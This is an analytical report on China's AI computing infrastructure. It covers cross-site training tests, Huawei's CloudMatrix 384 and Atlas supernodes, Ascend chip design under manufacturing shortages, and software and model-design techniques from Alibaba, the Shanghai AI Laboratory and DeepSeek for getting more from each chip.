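The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Gizmodo (2025) described a computing pool 1,243 miles wide that essentially let China's top computing centres work as a single system.

Science and Technology Daily did not cite a study for the 98 per cent. The most likely source is the white paper that Liu's laboratory had published in August, in which Zhou and colleagues report 97.95 per cent over the same distance. The match is uncertain because Liu also mentioned training steps of about 16 seconds, while those in the white paper took between 54 and 215 seconds. Liu may also have had another test in mind.

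The white paper's test used 24 Nvidia H20s in three servers. The researchers trained a model with 101 billion parameters, first in one cluster and then in two clusters connected by 2,000 kilometres of fibre. They compared how many tokens each chip processed per second.

| Samples per step | Conditions | Seconds per step | Speed relative to one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One site | 60.7 | 100% |
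| 30 | Two sites | 68.4 | 89% |
| 30 | Two sites, sending data while computing | 64.4 | 94% |
| 30 | Two sites, competing traffic, ordinary network | 171.1 | 35% |
| 30 | Two sites, competing traffic, reserved capacity | 70.2 | 86% |
| 128 | One site | 210.4 | 100% |
| 128 | Two sites | 214.8 | 98% |

The test avoided the 200-gigabyte exchange by keeping only one copy of the model. The researchers divided its layers into six stages, some at one site and the rest at the other, so only the intermediate results had to cross the long link. If the model had the usual width for its type, these came to about 4 gigabytes in each direction per step, a fiftieth of the full set of updates. Another run supports that estimate. When the researchers cut the link to 400 megabits per second, at which 4 gigabytes would take about 80 seconds to send, each step took 117 seconds longer.

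In each step, the later stages wait for the first results to reach them, and the early stages finish before the rest. Larger batches help because they spread this idle time over more work. But a developer can't keep enlarging the batch, because beyond some point the extra samples in each step improve the model less.

The H20's slow arithmetic also made the result look better. The two-site run with 128 samples lost 4.4 seconds out of 215. H100s could do the same calculations almost seven times as fast, in about 31 seconds, if they reached the same share of their peak speed. The same 4.4-second delay would then reduce efficiency to about 88 per cent. The researchers could hide more of the delay with further tuning, but a cluster of thousands of chips would send far more data than three servers.

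The 98 per cent figure is therefore believable for a small job under favourable conditions. It does not show that data centres across China work as one, or even that two large ones do. The researchers also ran a smaller model as two copies on 32 H20s, but reported no efficiency figure for that run. Their design keeps the exchange between copies inside each data centre.

The more useful finding may be that competing traffic made almost no difference to training speed when the researchers reserved part of the link for the job. On an ordinary link, the same traffic slowed training to about a third of its normal speed. The facility's engineers call a network with reserved capacity deterministic, because it guarantees the speed and delay of a connection.

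The speedup reported for another demonstration calls for more caution. Science and Technology Daily reported that the facility moved 72 terabytes of telescope data from Guizhou to a university in Hubei in about 1.6 hours, compared with 699 days over the traditional internet. But 699 days implies a connection of less than 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections. In a direct comparison at the same event, an ordinary channel carried 42 gigabits per second and the reserved one carried about 50. The ordinary channel fell below 1 gigabit per second only after the engineers added competing traffic.

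### What keeps the chips apart

Many idle chips can't be used for waiting jobs because the hardware and software are incompatible. A program written for Nvidia's chips won't run on Huawei's Ascend chips without changes, so a scheduler can't treat an idle Ascend cluster as spare capacity for every customer. Zhou and colleagues propose a library of ready-made software packages, so that the scheduler could pick one that matches the chips at the chosen site. Somebody would still have to write and update each package, and running one job on several makes of chip at once is even harder.

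Even basic network settings can conflict. Data centres that different organisations planned separately often use the same internal addresses, much as two towns can both have a 10 Main Street. Engineers have to add an extra layer of addressing before machines at the two sites can reach each other.

Transfer charges can cancel the savings from cheap western computing. The white paper describes a typical company job as a few dozen cards for about three days. Fifty cards running for three days use 3,600 card-hours. If a western centre charged 2 yuan less per card-hour than a local one, the customer would save 7,200 yuan on computing, so sending the job west would be worthwhile only if moving the data cost less than that. The transfer charge may be negligible for a company that sends a small dataset once, but it is probably significant for one that needs a reserved link for three days. In January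 2025, the central government promised lower charges for traffic between east and west.

Zhou and colleagues report that businesses distrust rented computing and worry about letting their data leave the building. When DeepSeek released its models in early 2025, many businesses bought self-contained machines that could run a model but usually couldn't train one. Liu and colleagues found that privacy concerns keep a large amount of valuable industrial data out of shared systems. Encryption and separate network channels protect data in transit, but the customer still has to trust the company that operates the chips.

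The hardest obstacle may be ownership, because the data centres' owners would have to let an outside system move their own customers down the queue. A job split between sites can run only when all its parts have chips at the same time. Suppose two jobs each need eight chips in Qingyang and eight in Hangzhou, and each city has only eight free. If one job takes the chips in Qingyang and the other takes those in Hangzhou, both will wait indefinitely while 16 chips do nothing. To prevent this, the white paper's scheduler reorders the queues at each site and can interrupt less urgent jobs.

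The centres' operators would also have to agree on which customers matter most. One centre's user ranks might run from "Anonymous" to "Administrator" and another's from "VIP 0" to "VIP 3", so the white paper includes a table that converts them to a common scale. The conversion is technically easy, but it is much harder to persuade a state telecom company and a private cloud company to treat each other's best customers as equal to their own.

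Zhou and colleagues conclude that these barriers between owners are becoming a greater constraint than differences between chips. None of the earlier Chinese tests they reviewed involved data centres with different owners. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, told People's Daily that it was still necessary to work out whether the network needs a single scheduling authority and how its members should share the benefits.

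Few customers need to split a job between data centres. Li and colleagues cite a study in which more than 98 per cent of large-model jobs needed fewer than 100 accelerators. Most of those jobs would fit in one data centre, so a scheduler could send each one to a suitable site without long-distance training. The few very large jobs use a disproportionate share of the chips, but their developers have strong reasons to avoid a shared network. Zhou and colleagues expect these developers to choose no more than three data centres, with the same owner and the same chips, preferably in the same city.

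Splitting a job between clusters is most useful when each has slightly too few free chips to run it alone. In one of the white paper's tests, a job needed three servers and no cluster had three available. The scheduler found enough chips across two clusters, but another user took some of them before the researchers could confirm the plan. The job started only after the scheduler interrupted someone else's work.

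## How does Huawei make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them?

Huawei concentrates on links inside a single building; links between cities are too slow for most of the traffic among chips working on the same model. Its chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's, so it joins more of them on a fast internal network and sells the group as one machine. Epoch AI says this is arguably where Huawei competes best with Nvidia.

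### Why chips wait for one another

A large model passes each token through a fixed sequence of layers. Chips that share a model can't start the next layer until they receive the results they need from one another, so the slowest chip or link limits the speed of the whole group.

DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, has 58 layers that contain experts. In each of these layers, a chip sends every token to eight experts, most of them on other chips, and then collects the results. Sending and collecting are separate exchanges, so one decoding step takes 116 exchanges.

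In Huawei's version of the model, each token takes up about 7.5 kilobytes when it is sent to an expert. A chip serving 96 users sends about 5.8 megabytes in the first exchange of each layer. The links between servers in DeepSeek's own Nvidia clusters, which run at 50 gigabytes a second, would need about 115 microseconds to carry that much, compared with 14 microseconds for a link of 400 gigabytes a second.

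Fast links only speed up messages between the chips they connect. Conventional AI servers hold eight chips each, and a slower network connects the servers. If a model's experts are spread evenly over 160 chips, about 95 per cent of the messages have to leave the server. With fast-linked groups of 72 chips, 55 per cent have to leave the group, and with a group of 384, none do. Nvidia has less need for such large groups because its chips are more powerful, so fewer of them can do the same work.

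### Inside CloudMatrix 384

Huawei launched its 384-chip supernode, the Atlas 900 A3, in March 2025. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that CloudMatrix 384 is the cloud service that runs on it and put the supernode's peak performance at 300 PFLOPS. At 16-bit precision, that equals about 300 H100s.

The main technical account comes from Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a paper by Huawei and the Chinese AI cloud company SiliconFlow. The machine has 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 ordinary processors (CPUs) in 48 servers. The servers fill 12 racks, and four more racks hold only network switches. Three separate networks connect the parts:

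| Network | What it connects | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Unified Bus | All accelerators and CPUs in the supernode | Traffic between experts, access to shared memory |
| RDMA network | Accelerators, including those in other supernodes | Handing requests from prefill to decode, training across supernodes |
| Cloud network | Servers and the rest of the data centre | Storage, management, outside users |

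The Unified Bus network joins the servers into a single supernode. Each server has seven switch chips, and each of those connects to its own set of 16 switch chips in the switch racks. The connections between servers have as much capacity as those within them, so all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3 per cent lower than within a server, and that data takes less than a microsecond longer to arrive.

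Any chip can also read from or write to any other chip's memory directly, without a CPU passing the data along, as Huawei's xDeepServe team explains in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). This saves time on small messages, where starting a transfer can take longer than the transfer itself.

The same network turns the CPUs' ordinary memory into a shared pool. In a conventional cluster, a chip might fetch data from its own server at 256 gigabytes a second but from another server at only 25. The scheduler therefore tries to send a user's follow-up question to the server that holds the earlier conversation, even if that server is busy. In CloudMatrix 384, every chip can reach the whole pool at about the same speed, so the scheduler can send the question to any free chip.

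Larger groups also leave fewer chips idle. A job that needs ten closely linked chips can't use five left over in one supernode and five in another. Zuo and colleagues used records of real jobs to simulate future demand, with jobs needing about ten linked chips on average. They could assign work to more than 94 per cent of the chips in 384-chip supernodes, but to less than 91 per cent in 224-chip ones.

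### One request, step by step

For their tests, Zuo and colleagues used 256 of the 384 chips to serve DeepSeek-R1. They divided 96 of them into six prefill groups of 16 and put the other 160 in one decode group. The CPUs' pooled memory served as a cache for all seven groups.

When a user continues a long conversation, the scheduler sends the request to a prefill group with little work. That group first checks the shared pool for the key-value (KV) cache of the earlier messages. This cache holds intermediate results for each token, which the model uses to process every later token. If the results are in the pool, the chips load them instead of calculating them again.

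The prefill group then processes the new part of the prompt, produces the first token of the answer and stores the new results in the pool. It sends a copy of the KV cache to the decode group over the RDMA network. This transfer happens only once per request, so a slower network is enough, and using it keeps the Unified Bus free for the constant traffic of decode.

In the decode group, each of the 320 dies (two per chip) holds one expert, because a die that had to run several in turn would delay the other dies. The model has 256 experts that handle only the tokens sent to them, and Huawei gives each of these its own die. Another 32 dies hold extra copies of some of them to balance the load, and the last 32 hold copies of a shared expert that handles every token.

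For each new token, the chips select eight experts, write the token's data directly into the memory of the dies that hold them, and combine the outputs. Huawei converts most of the numbers from 16 bits to 8-bit integers to shorten the messages and speed up the arithmetic, but keeps some sensitive calculations at 16 or 32 bits. The model also predicts one token ahead and checks the prediction in the next step, which saves a step whenever it is right.

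Huawei's commercial service also uses older hardware. xDeepServe runs some prefill on the Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor, and reserves the supernode for decode, which benefits more from the supernode's network. In another arrangement, it splits the model itself across all 768 dies in the supernode, with 288 running experts and 480 running attention, the part that relates each token to earlier ones.

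### How fast does it run?

Zuo and colleagues compared their results with figures others had published for the same model on Nvidia's H100 and H800. The prompts in Huawei's tests were about 4,000 tokens long.

| System | Prefill, tokens per second per chip | Decode, tokens per second per chip | Milliseconds per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei on Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 | 49.4 |
| SGLang, an open-source program, on H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 | 55.6 |
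| DeepSeek's live service on H800 | 4,026 | 1,850 | About 50 |
| DeepSeek's performance test on H800 | 7,839 | 2,325 | 50.2 |

At this speed, the decode group served 15,360 requests at once, and each user received about 20 tokens a second. Lowering the limit from 50 milliseconds per token to 15 made answers faster, but each chip could then serve only eight users instead of 96, and its output fell to 538 tokens a second.

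The higher prefill figure in the paper's abstract, 6,688 tokens per second, is a projection that assumes a perfectly even load across experts. The decode figure also assumes that 70 per cent of the model's guesses are right. If only half were right, and each step took the same time, the rate would fall to about 1,700 tokens per second. The SGLang figure assumes 70 per cent as well, so this affects the comparison less than it affects the absolute speed.

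Huawei gives most weight to output per unit of arithmetic speed. By that measure, its system processed 18 per cent more tokens than SGLang in prefill and 17 per cent more in decode. The prefill comparison is reasonably fair, because arithmetic speed usually limits that stage. But decode depends heavily on memory speed, where the 910C nearly matches the H100, at 3.2 terabytes a second against 3.35. Per unit of memory speed, Huawei's decode output is about 6 per cent lower than SGLang's and an eighth lower than in DeepSeek's performance test.

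The network measurements are more persuasive. With 256 participants and 128 tokens per participant, the two exchanges in each layer took 301 microseconds on CloudMatrix 384 and 554 on H800s, or about 17 and 32 milliseconds over 58 layers. (Huawei counts each die as a participant, so its side used half as many chips.) In another test, working on two batches at once, so that one can calculate while the other communicates, raised Huawei's decode speed by only 6 to 9 per cent. SGLang's developers reported a 35 per cent gain on H100s, presumably because their chips had been spending more time waiting for communication.

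Even so, Huawei's system left most of its network bandwidth unused. With 256 dies, the first exchange ran at 54 gigabytes a second per die, although the hardware can carry about 200. The H800s reached 39 gigabytes a second out of a possible 50. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their communication software scales poorly here and leave the problem for later work.

The shared memory pool produced the largest gains, though only for repeated text. When the system could reuse 90 per cent of a prompt, the cache made prefill 2.28 times as fast and cut the time to the first token by 59 per cent. Fetching the cache over the Unified Bus instead of the cloud network raised prefill speed by up to 52 per cent.

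Eight-bit arithmetic seems to have done little harm to the answers. The researchers tested their version and DeepSeek's official service on 16 sets of questions in English, Chinese, mathematics and programming. Huawei's version scored slightly lower on 11 and higher on five, and was never more than 0.73 percentage points behind.

The xDeepServe paper reports a higher decode peak of 2,400 tokens per second per chip at about 50 milliseconds per token. The commercial service usually aims for 35 milliseconds, so its everyday output is probably lower. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, a limit of 30 milliseconds halved the output per chip. Both papers come from Huawei. Epoch AI judges that there is too little evidence from real workloads to assume that good system design makes up for the weaker chips.

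### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's 72-chip rack

Nvidia's natural rival to a supernode is the NVL72, which joins 72 chips newer than the H100 and H800 in a single rack. SemiAnalysis compared the GB200 version with CloudMatrix 384 in April 2025. The prices below are rough figures from 2025 press reports, and the last column divides each ratio by the ratio for arithmetic.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Ratio | Ratio per unit of arithmetic |
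|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7 | 1 |
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 49 terabytes | 14 terabytes | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Total memory speed | 1,230 terabytes/s | 576 terabytes/s | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Power | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Price | About $8 million | About $3 million | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Huawei's machine is the more powerful of the two, but it needs more than five times as many chips. For the same amount of arithmetic, it costs about 60 per cent more and uses 2.3 times as much electricity. When memory speed limits the work, as it often does in decode, the gap narrows to about 25 per cent on price and 80 per cent on power use.

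A developer who can buy either machine has little reason to choose Huawei's. One who can't buy enough Nvidia chips may accept the extra electricity use, especially in a province where power is cheap. The need for extra chips is harder to accept because Huawei can make only a limited number.

Nvidia could also build larger groups. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia chooses not to because they need more switches and optical parts, which use power and break down. With stronger chips, Nvidia can keep most of the heavy traffic within a group of 72 chips.

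### Designing the Ascend 950 around shortages

Huawei accepted a slower chip in the Ascend 950, the successor to the 910C, so that it could make more of them. Both chips contain two logic dies. Each die measures about 665 square millimetres in the 910C and about 400 in the 950, according to Epoch AI. Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC to make the dies, and SMIC's process is less mature than TSMC's.

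Smaller dies help because a single defect can ruin a die. Suppose a factory has 0.2 defects per square centimetre, scattered at random, and each defect ruins the die it lands on. About 26 per cent of the large dies would work, against 45 per cent of the small ones. More of the small dies also fit on a silicon wafer, so a standard 300-millimetre wafer would yield roughly 28 good large dies or 79 good small ones. That is enough for 14 chips of the old design or nearly 40 of the new.

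Each 950 does 8-bit arithmetic at only about half the speed of an H100, while the 910C reaches about three-quarters. But at these made-up defect rates, the wafer of small dies still provides 20 H100-equivalents, compared with 11 from the wafer of large dies. The smaller design therefore gets more computing out of SMIC's limited capacity, provided Huawei can find memory for the extra chips.

Memory is also in short supply, which is why the 950 comes in two versions. Xu says the 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT is for decode and training. The 950DT gets the fast memory, with 144 gigabytes in the full version. Epoch AI assumes that the chips made in 2026 have only 96 gigabytes, which would let the same supply of high-bandwidth memory equip 50 per cent more chips.

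Huawei's Xu calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost kind of high-bandwidth memory, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type that CXMT was already making in quantity. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for the usual high-bandwidth design. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a custom part that falls between the two.

The 950PR's memory, whatever its type, is only half as fast as the 910C's. This matters less in prefill because the chip can apply each parameter it fetches to many tokens. At 8-bit precision, the 950PR can do about 625 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A one-byte parameter needs two operations per token, so the chip needs about 310 tokens per fetch to keep its arithmetic units busy. A 4,000-token prompt easily exceeds that, although a mixture-of-experts model needs larger batches because each expert processes only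 some of the tokens.

In decode, each user provides only a token or two at a time. Because the 950DT has faster memory, it needs only 125 tokens per fetch. The chip also has to read each user's KV cache separately, and serving more users doesn't reduce that work.

The split makes sense only if the operator runs prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, as Huawei's serving system does. An operator that ran both stages on the same chips would need fast memory in all of them.

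The 950 also has 2.5 times the network bandwidth of the 910C, and it can calculate directly with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, so engineers don't have to convert models to integers first.

### From the planned Atlas systems to the real ones

In September 2025, Xu announced two much larger supernodes. The Atlas 950 would join up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets and go on sale at the end of 2026. The Atlas 960 would follow a year later with 15,488 chips of the next generation. What Huawei has shown since then is smaller:

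| System | Accelerators | Peak 8-bit arithmetic | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 / Atlas 900 A3 | 384 | About 0.6 EFLOPS | More than 1,000 deployed; Huawei has published tests |
| Atlas 950, as shown | 1,024 | 1 EFLOPS | In commercial use; the figure is a rating |
| Atlas 950, full plan | 8,192 | 8 EFLOPS | Announced for late 2026 |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 8 EFLOPS | Launched, with sales due in the second half of 2027 |
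| Atlas 960, 2025 plan | 15,488 | 30 EFLOPS | Announced for late 2027 |

Huawei chose an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 for the first public display of the Atlas 950 (Li, 2026, *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*). The machine on display had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the number planned for the full system (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！新款AI芯片将提前9个月推出*).

Xu had said that the 8,192-chip version would have 6.7 times the computing power of the NVL144, a rack that Nvidia planned for late 2026. An eighth of the machine would have only about 84 per cent of the rack's computing power.

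A 1,024-chip machine may still be more practical than the full Atlas 950, which Epoch AI explains would consist of eight pods of 1,024 chips joined by another layer of switches. Unlike CloudMatrix 384, the full machine could not let all its chips communicate at full speed at once. Huawei's figure of 1 terabyte a second per chip is how fast a chip can send data into the network, and data going to a distant chip might be slowed by congestion. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this matters.

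Huawei's deputy chairman David Wang told the company's annual conference in Shanghai that the Atlas 950 was in commercial use by September. He also said customers had more than 1,000 of the older 384-chip machines, up from about 300 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). 董 says the 1,000 machines were Atlas 950s. That is unlikely, because 1,000 machines with 1,024 chips each would use almost all the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

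If all the older machines are full, together they contain 384,000 chips, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's production in 2025 alone. So most Ascend chips are probably in ordinary servers and don't benefit from the larger network.

The main announcement of the conference was the Atlas 960E, a supernode with the same peak performance as the full Atlas 950 but half as many chips, because each Ascend 960 should be twice as fast as a 950. Wang said the 960DT chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The supernode will take longer. *华为轮值董事长汪涛：昇腾960芯片将提前至2027年一季度发布* (王, 2026) dates the liquid-cooled version to the third quarter, but 董 dates it to the fourth.

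Huawei's SuperPoD network converts electrical signals to light within a few centimetres of the chips. Most large systems do this in separate plug-in modules, after the signal has lost strength in copper. According to Huawei's press release, reproduced in newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), 5,500 of the new converters replace 48,000 plug-in modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. TechNode gives 40,000 modules, but 48,000 fits the specifications better. Each module carries 0.8 terabits a second and each converter 7.2, so both sets would carry just under 40,000 terabits a second in total.

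The saving over ordinary optical modules is about as much power as an entire CloudMatrix 384 uses, or 134 watts for each of the 4,096 chips in this machine.

Huawei expects the greatest benefit in training. Wang said that communication takes up more than 40 per cent of training time in a conventional cluster of 100,000 chips. In a company simulation, building the cluster from supernodes of about 4,000 chips instead of eight-chip servers raised the share of peak arithmetic performance achieved by 2.75 times (Caijing, *华为全联接大会2026启幕*, 2026). Another Huawei executive, Yang Chaobin, gave a smaller improvement at the same event, from 20 to 35 per cent of peak (李, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, 2026).

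Yang's figure fits the 40 per cent better. If chips spend 43 per cent of their time on communication and a new network eliminates all of it, they get 1.75 times as much done, which matches the improvement from 20 to 35 per cent of peak. Even in that ideal case, they would have to be losing 64 per cent of their time to communication to get 2.75 times as much done. CAICT would consider even 35 per cent of peak less than fairly good, so the supernode's advantage looks large partly because the conventional cluster in the comparison runs so poorly.

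### What a bigger machine cannot fix

A supernode gets more work from its chips, but chip production still limits how many supernodes Huawei can build. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, enough for 39 full-size Atlas 950s if it used them for nothing else. Each Atlas 950 that goes to one developer uses chips that others could have used in smaller systems.

Demand for Huawei's AI chips exceeds supply. The company planned to offer clusters of Ascend 950s through its cloud service in China from 30 September and in other countries from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Three days after that report, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had postponed its wider plans abroad. Huawei could still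 rent chips to foreign customers rather than sell them.

Larger machines also break down more often. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a 384-chip system would have a failure about every five days and an 8,192-chip system one every five hours. Switches, cables and optical parts would cause further failures.

The amount of work lost in a failure depends on the software. The xDeepServe team's early system restarted the whole cluster after a fault. The newer one can replace a prefill or decode group separately, move experts to other chips and recalculate only the tokens affected by a brief network or memory error. Failures are harder to contain in training, where all the chips work on one job.

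Huawei has also tried to make the hardware more reliable. Xu said its optical connections detect a fault within about 100 nanoseconds and switch to another path, so a brief interruption doesn't affect the software. Huawei promises that the Atlas 960E will be available 99.8 per cent of the time, though no customer has yet had the machine long enough to check. That figure would still allow more than 17 hours of downtime a year.

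Weak software can waste much of the network's capacity, as the slow exchanges in Huawei's own tests suggest. CANN, the software developers use to program Ascend chips, is much less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. The larger Atlas machines will depend on CANN even more, because it has to assign tasks that exchange a lot of data to chips that are close together. Poor placement reduces the bandwidth between two chips by less than 3 per cent on CloudMatrix 384, but on a machine with 8,192 chips it could send the same traffic through several layers of shared switches.

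## How do software and model design get more from each chip?

Good software matters as much for ordinary servers as for Huawei's supernodes. Chinese companies and laboratories have found ways to run many models on one chip, train one model on several makes of chip, and design models that need less memory and arithmetic. Some have also spent years adapting their programs to Chinese chips.

### Sharing one chip among many models

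Cloud companies offer thousands of models, most of which have few users. At Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace, 94 per cent of 779 models received only 1.35 per cent of requests but took up 17.7 per cent of a fleet of 30,000 chips, according to *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Peking University and Alibaba. On average, each chip reserved for these models handled less than one request every five seconds.

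Several models rarely fit on one chip. An 80-gigabyte chip can hold at most two models of 14 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. Operators can load a model when a request arrives and replace it when the answer is finished, but answers take so long that this helps little. If there are M models, each receives λ requests a second and an answer takes T seconds on average, then:

expected number of models in use = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

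If the marketplace offers 100 models, and each receives 0.037 requests a second and takes about 17 seconds to answer one, 46 or 47 models are in use at any moment. The marketplace then needs about 47 chips to handle fewer than four requests a second.

The team's software, Aegaeon, switches models in the middle of an answer. It moves the first user's KV cache into the server's ordinary memory, loads a second model, generates some tokens for another user and then goes back to the first. Users needn't notice, because a chip can generate text faster than the service needs to deliver it. Alibaba's target is one token every 100 milliseconds. If a chip needed 25 milliseconds per token, it could produce 40 tokens in one second. Those would last the user four seconds at the target rate, leaving the chip three seconds for other models.

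Switching models this way could initially take tens of seconds. The team cut the delay by up to 97 per cent, to less than a second, by reusing parts of the serving program, keeping models in the server's memory and loading the next one early. In a test with 16 chips, ten ran decode for up to 70 models. The paper counts this as seven models per chip, but the other six chips were handling prefill, so the average across all 16 was a little over four.

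In live service, Aegaeon cut the number of Nvidia H20s serving 47 models by 82 per cent, from 1,192 to 213. Utilisation, which had ranged from 13 to 34 per cent across the models, rose to 48 per cent. The same work spread over all 1,192 chips would have kept them only about 9 per cent busy, so the original fleet probably included reserve chips that were almost idle. Alibaba Cloud (2025) says it has deployed Aegaeon's core techniques in its marketplace.

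Cutting the number of chips that serve rarely used models by 82 per cent would save a much smaller share of a whole company's chips. At Alibaba, these models occupied about 5,300 of 30,000 chips, so the cut would free about 4,400, or 15 per cent of the fleet. Sharing could also free some of the chips that operators reserve for bursts of demand for popular models, but not chips that are always busy.

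The gain also depends on how long users will wait. When the researchers cut the time limits to a fifth (2 seconds for the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one), Aegaeon did no better than an older program that keeps up to two models permanently on each chip.

### Training one model on several makes of chip

When no single supplier can deliver enough chips, organisations end up with several makes. In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe software from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that trains one model on all of them together. They tested it on four unnamed makes of chip with a 100-billion-parameter model.

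| Chip | 16-bit speed compared with Nvidia's A100 | Memory (gigabytes) | Training speed in a single-make cluster (tokens per second per chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1 times | 96 | 137 |
| B | 0.5 to 1 times | 64 | 144 |
| C | Less than 0.5 times | 32 | 46 |
| D | 1.5 to 2 times | 32 | 100 |

Chip D has the highest peak speed but trains more slowly than A or B because it has too little memory and must keep some of its data on the server's CPU side.

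The software divides the model's layers into consecutive stages and gives each stage to chips of one make. Chips of different makes exchange only intermediate results, and the heavier exchanges stay among identical chips. Faster chips get more layers. Suppose a model has 96 layers, and one make needs 1 millisecond per layer while another needs 2. If each takes 48 layers, the slow chips need 96 milliseconds and the fast ones are idle for half that time. If the fast chips take 64 layers and the slow ones 32, both finish in 64 milliseconds, and training runs 1.5 times as fast.

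Memory affects the division too. The early stages have to store intermediate results for more batches at once, so they go to the chips with the most memory. The software times each make on a single layer and then searches for the arrangement with the shortest estimated step:

step time = the largest value, over all stages i, of (b × Tᵢ + Uᵢ + the sum of T for the other stages)

Here b is the number of small batches in a step, Tᵢ is the time stage i takes to process one batch, and Uᵢ is the time it takes to update its parameters. The last term is the time a stage spends waiting for the others at the start and end of a step. It doesn't grow with b, so steps with more batches spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

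A cluster of 1,024 chips, 256 from each of four makes, trained at 104 per cent of the combined speed the four makes reached separately. The mixed cluster was faster because chips with little memory handled the later stages, where they no longer needed slow workarounds. In another test, on 1,408 chips of two makes, dividing the layers evenly made each training step take 26 per cent longer.

The 104 per cent result used steps of 8 million tokens, four times as many as in the separate runs. With 2 million tokens per step, the mixed cluster reached only 77 per cent. At that size, adding 256 D chips to a cluster of the other three makes raised its speed from about 75,000 to about 84,500 tokens a second. That gain was only 38 per cent of the speed the added chips could have reached alone. As with training across distant sites, developers can't always use the larger step.

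Different makes of chip also produce slightly different results because they round numbers and order calculations differently. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each make and compared its training error with that on an A100. The average difference was between 0.4 and 1.2 per cent, within the team's limit of 1.5 per cent, although 300 steps is a very short run. They also had to define standard versions of more than 300 basic operations. Every new make therefore requires engineering work before it can contribute to the cluster.

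### Designing models for restricted chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have slower links between chips than H100s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) explains how the company designed the model around its hardware.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training it takes about 250 billion operations per token. Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, takes 2,448 billion, nearly ten times as many.

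DeepSeek also shrank the KV cache. Most models keep separate results for many parts of the attention calculation. V3 compresses them into one much shorter list of numbers, using a conversion learned during training. It stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 7 gigabytes instead of 52. A group of chips with 200 gigabytes free after loading the model could hold 28 such conversations with V3's cache but only three with Llama's. Serving more users at once also makes decode more efficient.

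For much of V3's training, DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers where most developers used 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory, so the parameters fill 671 gigabytes instead of 1,342, and Nvidia's chips process them twice as fast. They are also less precise, so DeepSeek kept some numbers at 16 bits.

DeepSeek compensates for the H800's slow links by splitting each batch in two, so the chips can calculate for one half while the network carries data for the other. A step that needed 10 milliseconds of calculation and 8 of communication could then take about 10 milliseconds instead of 18.

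This method can't help once communication takes longer than calculation. Zhao and colleagues calculated the limit for a cluster whose links carry 50 gigabytes a second, with each chip holding one expert and processing 32 tokens at a time. Communication for the two halves takes 242 microseconds per layer, or 14.8 milliseconds over V3's 61 layers, so no user could receive more than 67 tokens a second, however fast the chips were. The links in Nvidia's 72-chip rack would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200. Scheduling on slow links is therefore only a partial substitute for a supernode.

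### What DeepSeek changed in 2026

DeepSeek's 2026 models save the most computation and memory on long prompts, such as those of AI agents working through large collections of documents or code. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. With a million tokens in its context, it needs 27 per cent of the arithmetic per new token and 10 per cent of the KV cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The smaller V4-Flash needs 10 per cent of V3.2's arithmetic and 7 per cent of its cache.

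According to the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, V4 saves memory by using one stored list of numbers for two purposes that normally need separate lists, which halves the cache. It also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens, reducing their size by a factor of about 4 in some layers and up to 128 in others. In the layers with lighter compression, the model then picks the entries that seem most relevant to the next token and ignores most of the rest.

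DeepSeek also stores the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. If the experts hold nearly all of V4-Pro's parameters, the model needs about 800 gigabytes of memory, half as much as it would at 8 bits. The arithmetic takes just as long, because current chips process these numbers no faster than 8-bit ones.

Users with short prompts benefit much less because their KV caches are already small. V4-Pro probably also needs more arithmetic than V3.2 to answer a short prompt, because it uses more parameters per token.

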